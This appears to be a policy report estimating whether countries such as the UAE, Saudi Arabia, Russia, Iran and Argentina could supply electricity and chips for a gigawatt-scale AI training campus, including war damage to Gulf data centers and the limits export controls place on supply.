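| Bahrain | 5,000 | 3,900, summer | 500 | 17 | 11% |
| Kazakhstan | 26,000 | 17,000, winter | −2,500 | 29 | 7% |
| Turkmenistan | 7,000 | 4,000, summer | about 0 | 77 | 2% |
| Algeria | 27,000 | 20,600, summer | 300 | 100 | 2% |
| Argentina | 43,000 | 30,300, summer | −5,000 | 50 | 4% |

A negative figure means the country lacks a full reserve at its peak even without a campus. Only the UAE and Saudi Arabia have about a gigawatt or more to spare, but all ten countries except Kuwait and Bahrain could fuel a dedicated plant with 7% or less of their gas.

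### The summer peak and the winter surplus

Air conditioning drives peak electricity demand in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi's demand reached 16.39 GW in the summer of 2022, according to MEES. On the day that TRENDS MENA describes, demand across the whole system was 7.7 GW, less than half that peak. Nuclear and solar plants supplied 6.2 GW of it, so most of the emirate's gas plants were idle.

A campus that draws the same power all year suits this pattern, because it can run on existing plants for about half the year. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI, analytics power Abu Dhabi’s strategy for more efficient energy use*, reports that the emirate generates around 100 TWh a year from roughly 25 GW of capacity. That is an average output of about 11.4 GW, or 46% of capacity.

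The summer is much tighter. For 2026:

1. Leaving out about 2,600 MW of solar, Abu Dhabi has some 22,400 MW of firm capacity.
2. MEES reports a forecast peak of 21.6 GW in 2029. Growth in a straight line from 2022 gives about 19,400 MW in 2026.
3. A 15% reserve brings the requirement to 22,300 MW.
4. About 100 MW is left over.

The forecast dates from 2023, before anyone had announced an AI campus, so the true margin is probably smaller. Most of the national surplus in the table belongs to Dubai and Sharjah, which have more gas plants than they need.

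Solar farms help in the afternoon, but buildings stay hot after dark, so electricity demand falls slowly. A campus that paused for the worst four hours of each day for 90 days would lose 4% of a year's computing.

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the Emirati and American presidents announced plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on nuclear, solar and gas power (U.S. Commerce Department, 2025). G42 leads the project. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42's subsidiary Khazna is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

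*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the full campus's consumption at a quarter of the country's current demand. *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026), a press release, puts it at 30% because it treats the campus's 5 GW as IT power and adds 18% for cooling and losses. If the 5 GW is instead the power of the whole facility, the campus would use 44 TWh a year, a quarter of the 173 TWh the country used in 2025.

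Eighteen percent looks optimistic for the hottest hours. McGeady and Riess, in *Great Power Competition*, cite a survey in which cooling used over 40% of the energy in Emirati data centers, which implies a PUE of at least 1.67. Khazna claims a PUE of about 1.5 in extreme heat. At that PUE, Stargate UAE's gigawatt of computing would draw 1,500 MW on a summer afternoon, 50% more than the reference load.

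Abu Dhabi is building new power supply for it. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) describes a $9.8 billion program consisting of the 1 GW round-the-clock solar and battery project discussed above, a 1 GW gas plant at Dhafra, and stronger transmission lines. The gas plant is financed, and the solar project will supply AI data centers among other customers (Zawya). Both plants should start operating in 2027. Together they would cover even the 1,500 MW, though with only a modest reserve.

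A developer could also generate its own power, since Abu Dhabi issues "self-supply" licenses for plants that serve one site (Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026)). Generating a gigawatt would take about 3% of the UAE's gas output, although the country already imports some gas from Qatar by pipeline.

Five gigawatts would be much harder. The same 44 TWh is nearly half of what Abu Dhabi generates now, and the emirate does not expect its demand to double until 2050 (The National, 2026). It had already concluded that it needs 9.3 GW of gas capacity by 2030, partly from extending the life of existing plants (Zawya). Another 22 GW of clean capacity should arrive across the country by 2031 (The National, *AI growth to drive 500% surge in data centre power demand*, 2026), but much of it will be solar, so far less will be firm. The energy minister called the growth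 in demand "overwhelming" (Argus Media, *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars*, 2025).

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that Stargate UAE had no computing running as of late November 2026. The National (2025) reported that in December 2025 more than 5,000 workers were on site and the first 200 MW was due in the third quarter of 2026. By late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave the date only as 2026. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Both dates are uncertain, because its latest sharp satellite image is a year old and a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, has been delayed by more than a year.

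The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced in May that the first batch of Nvidia's advanced AI chips had arrived (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). The U.S. Commerce Department had approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That many would draw about 66 MW, a third of the first phase's capacity. Microsoft has separate licenses for more than 60,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in the country (Fortune, 2025).

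Epoch AI infers from reported export agreements that G42 or Oracle could obtain 100,000 advanced chips a year. A gigawatt cluster would need about 530,000 GB300s, which would take about five years to obtain at that rate. Using Nvidia's newer racks, which draw more power, would cut this to about three years. At that pace, chip supply would be a tighter limit than electricity.

On power, the UAE rates "feasible now", and it has made more physical progress toward a gigawatt than any other country in this group.

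### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's grid is more than twice the size of the UAE's and could easily survive the sudden loss of a campus. Its 1,000 MW of spare capacity at the summer peak is only just enough for one, but demand falls by more than a third in winter. Contractors are building more than 10,000 MW of gas plants that should start up from 2027 onward, though ordinary demand growth of perhaps 2,500 MW a year will use much of that.

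Saudi Arabia consumes all the gas it produces and still burns oil in some power stations. The new Jafurah shale field should produce about 20 billion cubic meters a year by 2030, and one gigawatt-scale campus would use a tenth of that.

The country's AI company is Humain, which the state's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. It wants 1.9 GW of computing by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. All the data centers in the kingdom, of every kind, came to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. Humain's main announced sites are much smaller than its target:

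| Site | Capacity | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh and Dammam | up to 100 MW each at first | planned for the second quarter of 2026 |
| Data center for xAI | 500 MW | announced November 2025 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW, within a planned 1,500 MW campus | under construction, first power in 2028 |

Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025) describes the Riyadh and Dammam plans, Fortune (2025) reports the xAI deal, and NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) gives the Oxagon schedule. The four sites total 800 MW, less than half of the 2030 target. They would rely mainly on the national grid, although NEOM, the new city that includes Oxagon, expects its site to use some renewable energy.

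Humain also agreed with Nvidia and Amazon to install 150,000 chips in Riyadh, which would draw about 280 MW if all were GB300s. The Commerce Department's first approval covered 35,000 chips, the same number as its approval for G42.

Money may be the tighter limit for Saudi Arabia. Hancock reports that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to depend less on the state, and that Humain hopes to raise $2.5 billion from investors for new data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion, so that sum would pay for about 7% of a similar cluster. Humain wants to list on the stock market by 2029, which would be too late to fund most of the construction. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal thinks the country's AI and cloud plans could need up to $42 billion by 2030 even if only about half the announced capacity goes ahead.

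Saudi Arabia rates "feasible now" because it could power one campus within two years. But on Humain's current schedule, no single site would reach a gigawatt before the end of the decade.

### Qatar, Oman, Kuwait and Bahrain

Demand also peaks in summer in Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Oman, but their grids are much smaller. Their power systems are synchronized at 50 Hz with each other and with the UAE's, so they share inertia. However, the lines connecting them were designed to carry roughly 400 to 1,200 MW to each country, and losing a gigawatt of load could overload the weaker lines. In all four countries, the campus would be safer with its own power plant.

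**Qatar** has one of the largest gas supplies in the world, and a campus would use about 1% of its gas output. The state's investment fund and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture in December 2025. Large new power plants are coming, but they will mostly meet growth in domestic demand. A campus that generated its own power with engines could be running in about three years. Qatar rates "feasible with dedicated power".

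**Oman** also exports LNG and could fuel a campus with about 5% of its gas. Its summer power surplus of perhaps 700 MW would cover part of the load. Its greatest advantage is that its main ports lie outside the Strait of Hormuz, so ships can deliver turbines and transformers without passing Iran's coast. It has announced no AI project near a gigawatt. Oman rates "feasible with dedicated power".

**Kuwait** has oil but not enough gas, so it imports LNG. Some of its 20,000 MW of plants are old or under repair each summer, and the government cut power to some areas in June 2024 and again in April 2025. A 2,700 MW gas plant under construction at Al-Zour would only just fill the gap in the table. A dedicated campus plant would have to run on more LNG, all of which has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Because a hostile neighbor can cut off that supply, it isn't firm, and Kuwait rates "feasible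 only below a gigawatt".

**Bahrain** has also begun importing LNG as its own gas runs short. Its Alba aluminum smelter made about 1.6 million tonnes of metal in 2024, which takes around 2,600 MW of continuous power, nearly all from the smelter's own gas plants. Closing two fifths of the smelter would free a gigawatt, with fuel supply and power lines already in place. But aluminum is one of the country's main exports, and nothing suggests that Bahrain would cut production. Without that power, it rates "feasible only below a gigawatt".

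### Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan

Kazakhstan's electricity demand peaks in winter. Perhaps 17,000 MW of its 26,000 MW of generating capacity is reliably available, because many of its coal plants date from Soviet times and break down often. It imports power from Russia when demand is highest. Its grid is synchronized with Russia's, so losing a campus's load would barely disturb the frequency, but the lines between the coal-rich north and the populous south are weak.

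Kazakhstan's government has announced a "data center valley" in Pavlodar, a northern region with large coal mines and several power stations, and has spoken of up to 1 GW there. The location makes sense because cold air would do most of the cooling, the transmission lines are strong, and the reference load would burn about 5.5 million tonnes of local coal a year, about 5% of what the country mines. Most of the generating capacity has yet to be built, and new coal units take around five years.

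In November 2025 Kazakhstan also announced a $2 billion deal for Nvidia chips. At $3 million a rack, that buys about 670 racks, which would draw 90 MW. Kazakhstan rates "feasible with dedicated power", at the slow end of the range.

Turkmenistan has some of the world's largest gas reserves and sends much of its output to China. Nearly all its power plants burn gas, and it exports electricity to its neighbors, so it has little firm capacity left over. The Turkish company Çalık finished a 1,574 MW combined-cycle plant near Mary in 2018 with GE turbines, which shows that the country can get a large plant built. A similar plant for one campus would need about 2% of the country's gas output.

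Turkmenistan rates "feasible with dedicated power", but a developer would have to bring almost everything except the gas. The country is landlocked, so heavy equipment has to cross the Caspian Sea or come by rail through Iran, Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. The internet is slow, state-controlled and heavily censored, though a training run needs little outside bandwidth. Cryptocurrency mining became legal in January 2026, but the country has no large computing site that a developer could learn from.

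### Algeria

Algeria's demand reached about 20,600 MW in the summer of 2025, and a 15% reserve takes up nearly all of its remaining working capacity. In winter, several thousand megawatts of its gas plants are idle. A gigawatt cluster on a grid that size would need careful protection, such as a large battery at the connection.

Algeria consumes about half of the 100 billion cubic meters of gas it produces each year and exports the rest, mostly to Italy and Spain under long contracts. Domestic demand keeps growing, so each additional power plant reduces exports. A gigawatt-scale campus would use about 4% of the exported gas, and an AI developer could easily pay what foreign buyers pay for it.

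Algeria also has a turbine factory near Batna, which its state utility runs with GE. The factory still depends on GE for parts and designs, so it would help a developer avoid the queue only if GE cooperated.

Algeria's own plans for AI data centers are small, and it has announced nothing near a gigawatt. It rates "feasible with dedicated power".

### Argentina

Argentina has no spare generating capacity at peak demand. When demand reached a record of about 30,300 MW on a hot evening in February 2025, the country had to import power from its neighbors, because much of its 43,000 MW of installed capacity consists of old gas plants, dams whose output varies by season, and wind farms.

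Gas output from Argentina's Vaca Muerta shale formation, in northern Patagonia, has grown so quickly that pipelines to Buenos Aires struggle to carry it all. In winter, homes far from the wells burn so much gas for heating that some power plants switch to liquid fuel. A campus near the wells would avoid both problems and use about 4% of national gas output. The region also has several large dams with 500 kV lines to the capital, where a developer could get a strong grid connection for backup.

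In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, a little-known Argentine company, signed a letter of intent for Stargate Argentina, a 500 MW site in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion. The site would have half the reference load, and the letter does not commit either company to building it. Argentina has defaulted on its debts several times, so the plan depends on OpenAI or another creditworthy customer guaranteeing enough revenue to satisfy lenders.

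Patagonia is cool, dry and thinly populated, and oil companies already bring heavy equipment and foreign crews there. Argentina rates "feasible with dedicated power". If funding were available, it would be one of the easier countries in that group to build in.

### What the war did to Gulf data centers

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, and Iran soon attacked Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. Hancock describes these as the first military attacks to target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centers. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions, but its Gulf services were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

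ACLED, which records political violence, counted at least 172 attacks by Iran and its allies on non-military infrastructure in the six Gulf states between February 28 and July 30:

| Country | Share of attacks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 28% | 48 |
| Kuwait | 25% | 43 |
| Bahrain | 20% | 34 |
| Saudi Arabia | 16% | 28 |
| Qatar and Oman | the remaining 11% | 19 |

Almost half of the attacks hit energy sites, a category that includes power and desalination plants. Drones seriously damaged two plants in Kuwait that make both electricity and water, according to Al Jazeera's *Kuwait’s power, water plants damaged as Iran keeps attacking Gulf states*. Fortune (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia and the UAE have built storage and pipelines to cover short interruptions in water supply, while Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait have fewer backups. A campus with dry cooling could keep running through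 a water shortage, but its staff and the surrounding city could not go without water.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. A Reuters report in The Straits Times places the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

The UAE has since changed its plans. Sources told Reuters that the 1 GW cluster would go ahead at its original site with some extra protection, while the rest of the 5 GW would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

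Splitting the cluster across several sites is technically reasonable. The UAE is only a few hundred kilometers across, so fiber could link the sites into one training run, and a strike on one would leave the others working. This would require more substations and transformers. Burying the halls would offer limited protection, because 1,000 MW of heat would still have to leave through coolers at the surface, and the transformers and generators, which are slow to replace, would probably stay outside.

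The Middle East Institute argues that Iran's strikes did not change the fundamentals of the Gulf's AI push. Events since then partly support that. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that state-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus through the war, and Humain says its schedule hasn't moved. The private investors the Gulf now wants to attract are more sensitive to war risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of a new data center in ten countries and found that an 18-month delay from war would drop the UAE from near the top to fourth place.

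A haven would also risk attack by the governments behind an AI agreement. Iran's drones put ordinary data centers out of service for months, and the United States or China could do far more damage to a single campus.

### Dependence on American chips and companies

The two Gulf states that meet the energy requirement have tied their AI plans to the United States more closely than almost any other country. In exchange for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times.

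According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 10 lets Emirati government agencies and a short list of approved companies import advanced chips without a license. Anyone else in the country still needs one. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are on the list, but they will have to reapply to stay on it if they don't become American companies by April 6, 2027. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American firms, Hancock reports. Saudi Arabia doesn't have the same status, and one analyst told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

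If the United States signed an agreement to limit training, it could stop chip shipments to the UAE and order American owners, cloud companies and engineers to withdraw. The Emirati government could seize the hardware already in the country and keep running it for years as parts slowly failed. But it would have only the hardware that had arrived by then, which in December 2026 is probably enough to draw a few hundred megawatts at most.

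Outside the UAE, the United States enforces its license rule for advanced chips mainly in countries on three lists of destinations it considers risky. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan are all on one of them. Algeria and Argentina aren't, so a developer could currently ship chips to either without a license, unless its headquarters or parent company were in China or another listed country. That makes Argentina look better than its grid alone would suggest. The advantage could disappear quickly, because the Commerce Department can change the lists by publishing a rule, and its July rule for the UAE took effect before it appeared in print.

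## Sanctioned hosts: Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran have the world's two largest natural gas reserves, and both build their own turbines and large transformers. Sanctions keep most advanced chips out of both countries, so this section assesses electricity and hardware separately. The table uses round numbers for 2024 and 2025, except for Iran's installed capacity, which is from June 2026.

| | Russia | Iran |
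|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 250,000 MW | 100,000 MW |
| Peak demand | 170,000 MW, winter | 80,000 MW or more, summer |
| Annual supply | 1,170 TWh | 380 TWh |
| Reference load as share of supply | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Gas output (billion cubic meters a year) | 650 | 265 |
| Share of gas one campus would burn | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Spare firm capacity at the peak | about 1,500 MW | about −31,000 MW |

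The reference load is under 3% of supply in both Russia and Iran, and a country can usually absorb a campus below that level. Iran is an exception because the 3% screen assumes that a country already meets its own demand, which Iran does not.

### Russia's surplus and where it lies

Russia's spare capacity depends on how many of its old thermal plants are working on a January evening. These shares are estimates:

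| Plant type | Installed (MW) | Share counted at the winter peak | Counted (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, coal and other thermal | 165,000 | 85% | 140,000 |
| Hydropower | 50,000 | 65% | 32,500 |
| Nuclear | 28,500 | 90% | 25,500 |
| Wind and solar | 5,500 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 249,000 | | 198,000 |

Subtracting the 170,000 MW peak, a 15% reserve of 25,500 MW and about 1,000 MW of exports leaves 1,500 MW. That is enough for one campus, but counting 80% of the thermal plants instead of 85% would leave the grid almost 7,000 MW short of a full reserve. Average demand is only about 134,000 MW, though, so a campus that cut its power use on the coldest evenings would have plenty for the rest of the year.

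Russia has already supplied more than a gigawatt to computing. In 2024 President Putin put the electricity use of cryptocurrency miners at about 16 TWh a year, an average of 1,800 MW. The miners gathered where power was cheap, and some of those regions ran short of electricity. From January 2025 the government banned mining until 2031 in ten regions, six in the North Caucasus and four in occupied Ukraine. In April 2025 it extended the ban to southern Irkutsk, a part of Siberia with cheap hydropower. Planners forecast shortages in several regions by about 2030, so the bans are a fairly good guide to which regions are unsuitable for a cluster.

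| Region | Power balance | Prospects for a campus |
|---|---|---|
| Volga, Urals and western Siberia | surplus, mostly gas | best; the two gas plants at Surgut total about 9,000 MW |
| Northwest | surplus, largely nuclear | good, but weak lines trap some of the power |
| Moscow and central Russia | growing shortage near the capital, surplus at outlying nuclear plants | possible beside a nuclear plant |
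| Central Siberia | large dams that mainly supply aluminum smelters | possible if a smelter closes |
| Southeastern Siberia and the Far East | short | poor |
| South and North Caucasus | short | poor |

A smelter that makes a million tonnes of aluminum a year, about the size of the one at Bratsk, draws roughly 1,700 MW. Closing it would free more than the reference load, with lines and transformers already in place. Western Siberia could host the load without closing anything. The load would take about a ninth of the capacity of the Surgut plants, which burn gas from nearby oil fields.

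The grid could also remain stable if the campus disconnected. Russia's synchronous grid is one of the largest in the world. A grid with a peak demand of 25,000 MW needs only ordinary precautions for a gigawatt load, and Russia's peak is almost seven times that. Cold air would provide most of the cooling.

Building far from Ukraine would only partly protect a Russian cluster from the war. Ukrainian drones struck power stations in western Russia in late 2025 and reached a refinery in Tyumen, about 2,000 km from the border. A gigawatt-scale campus would be a much bigger target than most of the sites they have hit.

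### Russia's nuclear plans

Russian officials present nuclear power as the country's main advantage in AI. Gennady Krasnikov, the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, made that argument in September, according to RIA Novosti (2026). Kommersant (2026) reports that Putin told an AI conference in November that Russia should develop power sources for data centers, including large and small nuclear plants. He also proposed public-private partnerships to build the data centers faster. Russia has 11 operating nuclear plants.

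New reactors will arrive too late to affect a two-year test. Enerdata's *Russia announces plans for 30 GW of new nuclear power capacity* (2026) describes a plan for the Far East, Siberia and the Urals that would roughly double Russia's nuclear capacity. But large Russian reactors usually take seven years or more to build, and some of the new ones will only replace old units. Engineers are also developing reactors of 5 to 50 MW for data centers (ServerNews, 2026), but a gigawatt would take at least 20 of them.

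An existing nuclear plant is more useful. The Kalinin plant, northwest of Moscow, has four 1,000 MW reactors and already has a 48 MW-design data center next to it. A campus there could have a strong grid connection from the start, but it would leave less power for the grid around Moscow.

### Building plants without Western turbines

If the Russian government didn't want to use existing electricity supply, it would have to build a gas plant, which sanctions would slow. Siemens, GE and Mitsubishi supplied most of the large, efficient gas turbines that Russia installed before 2022, but all three have since stopped selling and servicing turbines there. An 850 MW unit planned at Zainsk in Tatarstan was going to use one of GE's largest turbines until GE withdrew.

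Russian factories can replace the Western machines with smaller, less efficient ones. Power Machines makes a turbine of about 170 MW based on an older Siemens design, and the state-owned United Engine Corporation makes one of about 110 MW. Adding a steam turbine that runs on exhaust heat raises the output of a 170 MW machine to around 250 MW. Four of these blocks would supply the reference load, and a fifth or sixth would cover breakdowns. The two companies together plan to make roughly ten large turbines a year, so one campus would take about half a year's output, ahead of the aging plants that need replacements.

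A plant of this type burns about a fifth more gas than the best Western design, but this hardly matters in Russia. Its annual pipeline gas sales to Europe have fallen by more than 100 billion cubic meters since 2021, and one campus would burn about 2% of that amount each year. Russia can also build conventional steam plants with only domestic equipment. These use more fuel but don't need gas turbines.

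### Russia's AI sites today

Russia's existing computing sites are small. The largest known data center run by an AI developer is probably in Kaluga and belongs to Yandex, a Russian internet company. It is designed for about 63 MW, a sixteenth of the reference load. Yandex's best-known supercomputer, Chervonenkis, has about 1,600 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and needs roughly a megawatt.

Nobody is building a gigawatt AI campus in Russia. The most ambitious idea came in October from Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, who said that Russia and the United States were discussing joint data centers, some of them using Russian nuclear power, according to the Ukrainian news outlet Focus (2026). An American partner could supply the chips if Washington granted licenses, but the campus would then depend on the US government, which might sign an agreement to limit AI.

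Russia would rate "feasible now" on electricity alone, but the chips it could realistically obtain would fill only a fraction of a gigawatt campus, so its rating is "feasible only below a gigawatt".

### Iran's summer and winter shortages

Iran's electricity shortage predates this year's war. In the summers of 2024 and 2025, its power plants could deliver about 65,000 MW at the peak, while demand was 80,000 MW or more. Officials put the gap at 14,000 to 20,000 MW. Gas turbines lose output in extreme heat, drought had lowered the reservoirs, and many plants were old or under repair. The government closed offices and cut power to factories during the worst weeks.

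Israel struck Iranian gas facilities during a 12-day war in June 2025, but this year's war has done much more damage. Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency, reported in June that 40 days of strikes had badly damaged more than 7,000 MW of power plants, about 7% of total capacity, and that crews had restored more than 2,500 MW. In July the head of the state grid company said that about 4,200 MW was still offline during a heat wave, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran's Power Grid Under Heavy Strain After War Damage, Heat Wave* (2026). The reported figure was still 4,200 MW in late November, which suggests that repairs have stalled or officials have not updated it.

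Applying the formula to these figures gives:

1. Output at the summer peak before the war was about 65,000 MW.
2. Subtracting 4,200 MW of war damage leaves 60,800 MW.
3. Demand of 80,000 MW and a 15% reserve come to 92,000 MW.
4. The shortfall is about 31,000 MW, and the campus would add another 1,000 MW to demand.

The shortfall without any reserve is still about 19,000 MW. Some of that demand may have disappeared as factories closed, but many more would have to close before Iran had a surplus.

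Winter brings a different shortage, because homes need gas for heating. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock* reports that Iran generates 86% of its electricity from gas and that strikes damaged four gas-processing sites. The government expects a gas deficit of up to 430 million cubic meters a day this winter. The reference load would burn about 5.2 million a day, so a deficit of that size equals the gas 82 such campuses would use. The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026) reports that Iran has struggled to restore the processing capacity it lost at South Pars, its largest gas field.

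Rolling power cuts began in Iran on November 22. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network* reports that the national electricity company blamed fuel supplies, and that the cuts last two hours every other day, or up to two hours a day in some areas. One lawmaker said electricity shortages had put 600,000 people out of work in six months.

### Could Iran feed a campus without cutting off others?

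Iran couldn't supply a gigawatt campus from its grid without longer blackouts. Average demand is about 43,000 MW. If every customer lost power for two hours in every 48, the cuts would save about 1,800 MW on average. Freeing another 1,000 MW for a campus would lengthen the cuts to just over three hours. Iran's only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, produces about a gigawatt, but giving all of it to a campus would leave other customers short by the same amount.

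The best alternative is the gas that Iran now flares at its oil fields, roughly 20 billion cubic meters a year, or about ten times what one campus would burn. The Iranian company MAPNA makes gas turbines of around 185 MW from a Siemens design, so Iran could build the plant without Western suppliers. But a developer would first have to collect the gas from scattered wells, remove its toxic sulfur compounds and build pipelines, which would take several years even in peacetime. The government would also have good reasons to send the gas to its existing power stations instead.

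Water is less of an obstacle than power. In November 2025, after years of drought, President Masoud Pezeshkian warned that residents might have to leave Tehran if it didn't rain. With evaporative cooling, the reference load would use about 1% to 2% of the city's water supply. Dry cooling would avoid that, but it would need up to 200 MW more power on the hottest afternoons, when Iran's electricity shortages are worst. A campus on the Gulf coast could use seawater, but it would be near gas plants that have already been attacked.

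A gigawatt campus in Iran would be vulnerable to American strikes because it would concentrate tens of billions of dollars of equipment in one place, with coolers and transformers visible from space. The United States has said it has enough money to continue strikes through the end of January. Iran's energy minister said in August that even a full-scale American attack couldn't bring down the country's widely dispersed grid, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Energy minister* (2026), but even if that is true, a campus would be a single target. The American naval blockade of Iranian vessels, in force since April, would also make deliveries harder, although freight trains can still bring equipment from China.

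Iran rates "notional". Ending the war and repairing the gas plants would remove its worst problem, but it would still have to close a power shortfall of roughly 15,000 MW before a campus could use the grid without displacing other users. It would also have the same trouble as Russia getting chips.

### How many restricted chips have arrived

The United States bans exports of advanced AI chips to both countries. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which include nearly everything TSMC makes for Nvidia and AMD. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also restrict exports to Russia. Some chips get through, but there are few estimates of how many.

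The best public figure for Russia comes from trade records that Bloomberg examined in 2024. They showed that 1,111 Dell servers designed for top AI chips, worth about $300 million, reached Russia between April and August of that year. If each server held eight H100s, together they would hold about 8,900 chips, which would draw 12 MW of IT power. An H100 campus at the reference load would hold 590,000 chips, or 66 times as many. Other shipments have probably reached Russia, but filling a campus would take dozens of that size. Public estimates for Iran are even scarcer, and its known computing sites are much smaller than Russia's.

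Chip smuggling into China gives a rough upper limit for what an illicit market can supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China the year before, with a median of 140,000. China has far more money and more AI companies than Russia or Iran, yet 140,000 chips would fill only about a quarter of the reference campus.

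Controls also constrain a site after its chips arrive, because failed chips need replacing. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would need 5,000 replacements a year, more than half the number in the Dell shipments.

### Horinger, a test of Chinese chips

Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend, and its campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the best evidence of what they can do at scale. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

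Cottier and Bye applied Epoch AI's cooling-equipment method to satellite images. They excluded one zone with too few cooling towers for AI servers and estimated that four other buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Moving fans and water vapor above the towers suggested that three of the buildings were running. Based on estimates of Huawei's sales, the buildings likely held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's 1.1 million.

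Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site is using only 170 MW of IT power because some racks are empty and the fourth building isn't running yet. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building started up 20 months later. Epoch AI expects 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Scaling Horinger up gives an estimate for the reference load:

- Its 113,000 chips use 170 MW, or 1.5 kW each.
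- At that rate, 800 MW of IT power would run about 530,000 Ascend chips.
- They would equal about 380,000 H100s, or 39% of what the chips at Abilene would provide on the same electricity.
- At Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion, the site would cost about $30 billion.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another Chinese campus with Ascend chips, possibly for ByteDance, that should reach 700 MW of IT power and 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. This also suggests that Ascend chips can, at least on paper, fill a campus of nearly the reference size.

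Software makes the comparison less certain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* called Chinese software bug-prone and unstable, but concluded that developers could train on Chinese chips at extra cost when Western ones were hard to get. Shan and Patel (2026) are more positive in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. After testing Huawei's newer 950PR chip, they call the company's software ecosystem mature and credit engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with improving it. A Russian developer would probably need help from Huawei or DeepSeek, or a long period of trial and error.

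### How many chips China could spare

China has few chips to spare because Huawei can't meet demand at home. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company had no plans to expand abroad for now, although it supplies a small number of foreign customers (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, also reported in September that the company had put its expansion abroad on hold. Its Ascend 910C chip had already sold out in August (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026).

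Prices have risen as a result. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (金角财经, 2026) reports that quotes for the newest Ascend 950DT increased by 20% to 50% in two months, and that the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000. Domestic buyers are also placing very large orders. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (Channel Insider, 2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

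In its study of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The table shows how long it would take to fill the reference campus with different shares of that output, assuming 1.5 kW per chip and no failures.

| Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Chips a year | IT power added each year | Time to reach 530,000 chips |
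|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30,000 | 45 MW | 18 years |
| 5% | 75,000 | 110 MW | 7 years |
| 10% | 150,000 | 225 MW | 3.5 years |
| 35% | 530,000 | 800 MW | 1 year |

China seems unlikely to give up more than a few percent of its chips while its own companies are waiting for them. Huawei's output may not grow quickly, because it is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. About 430,000 of this year's chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch AI assumes this supply will run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

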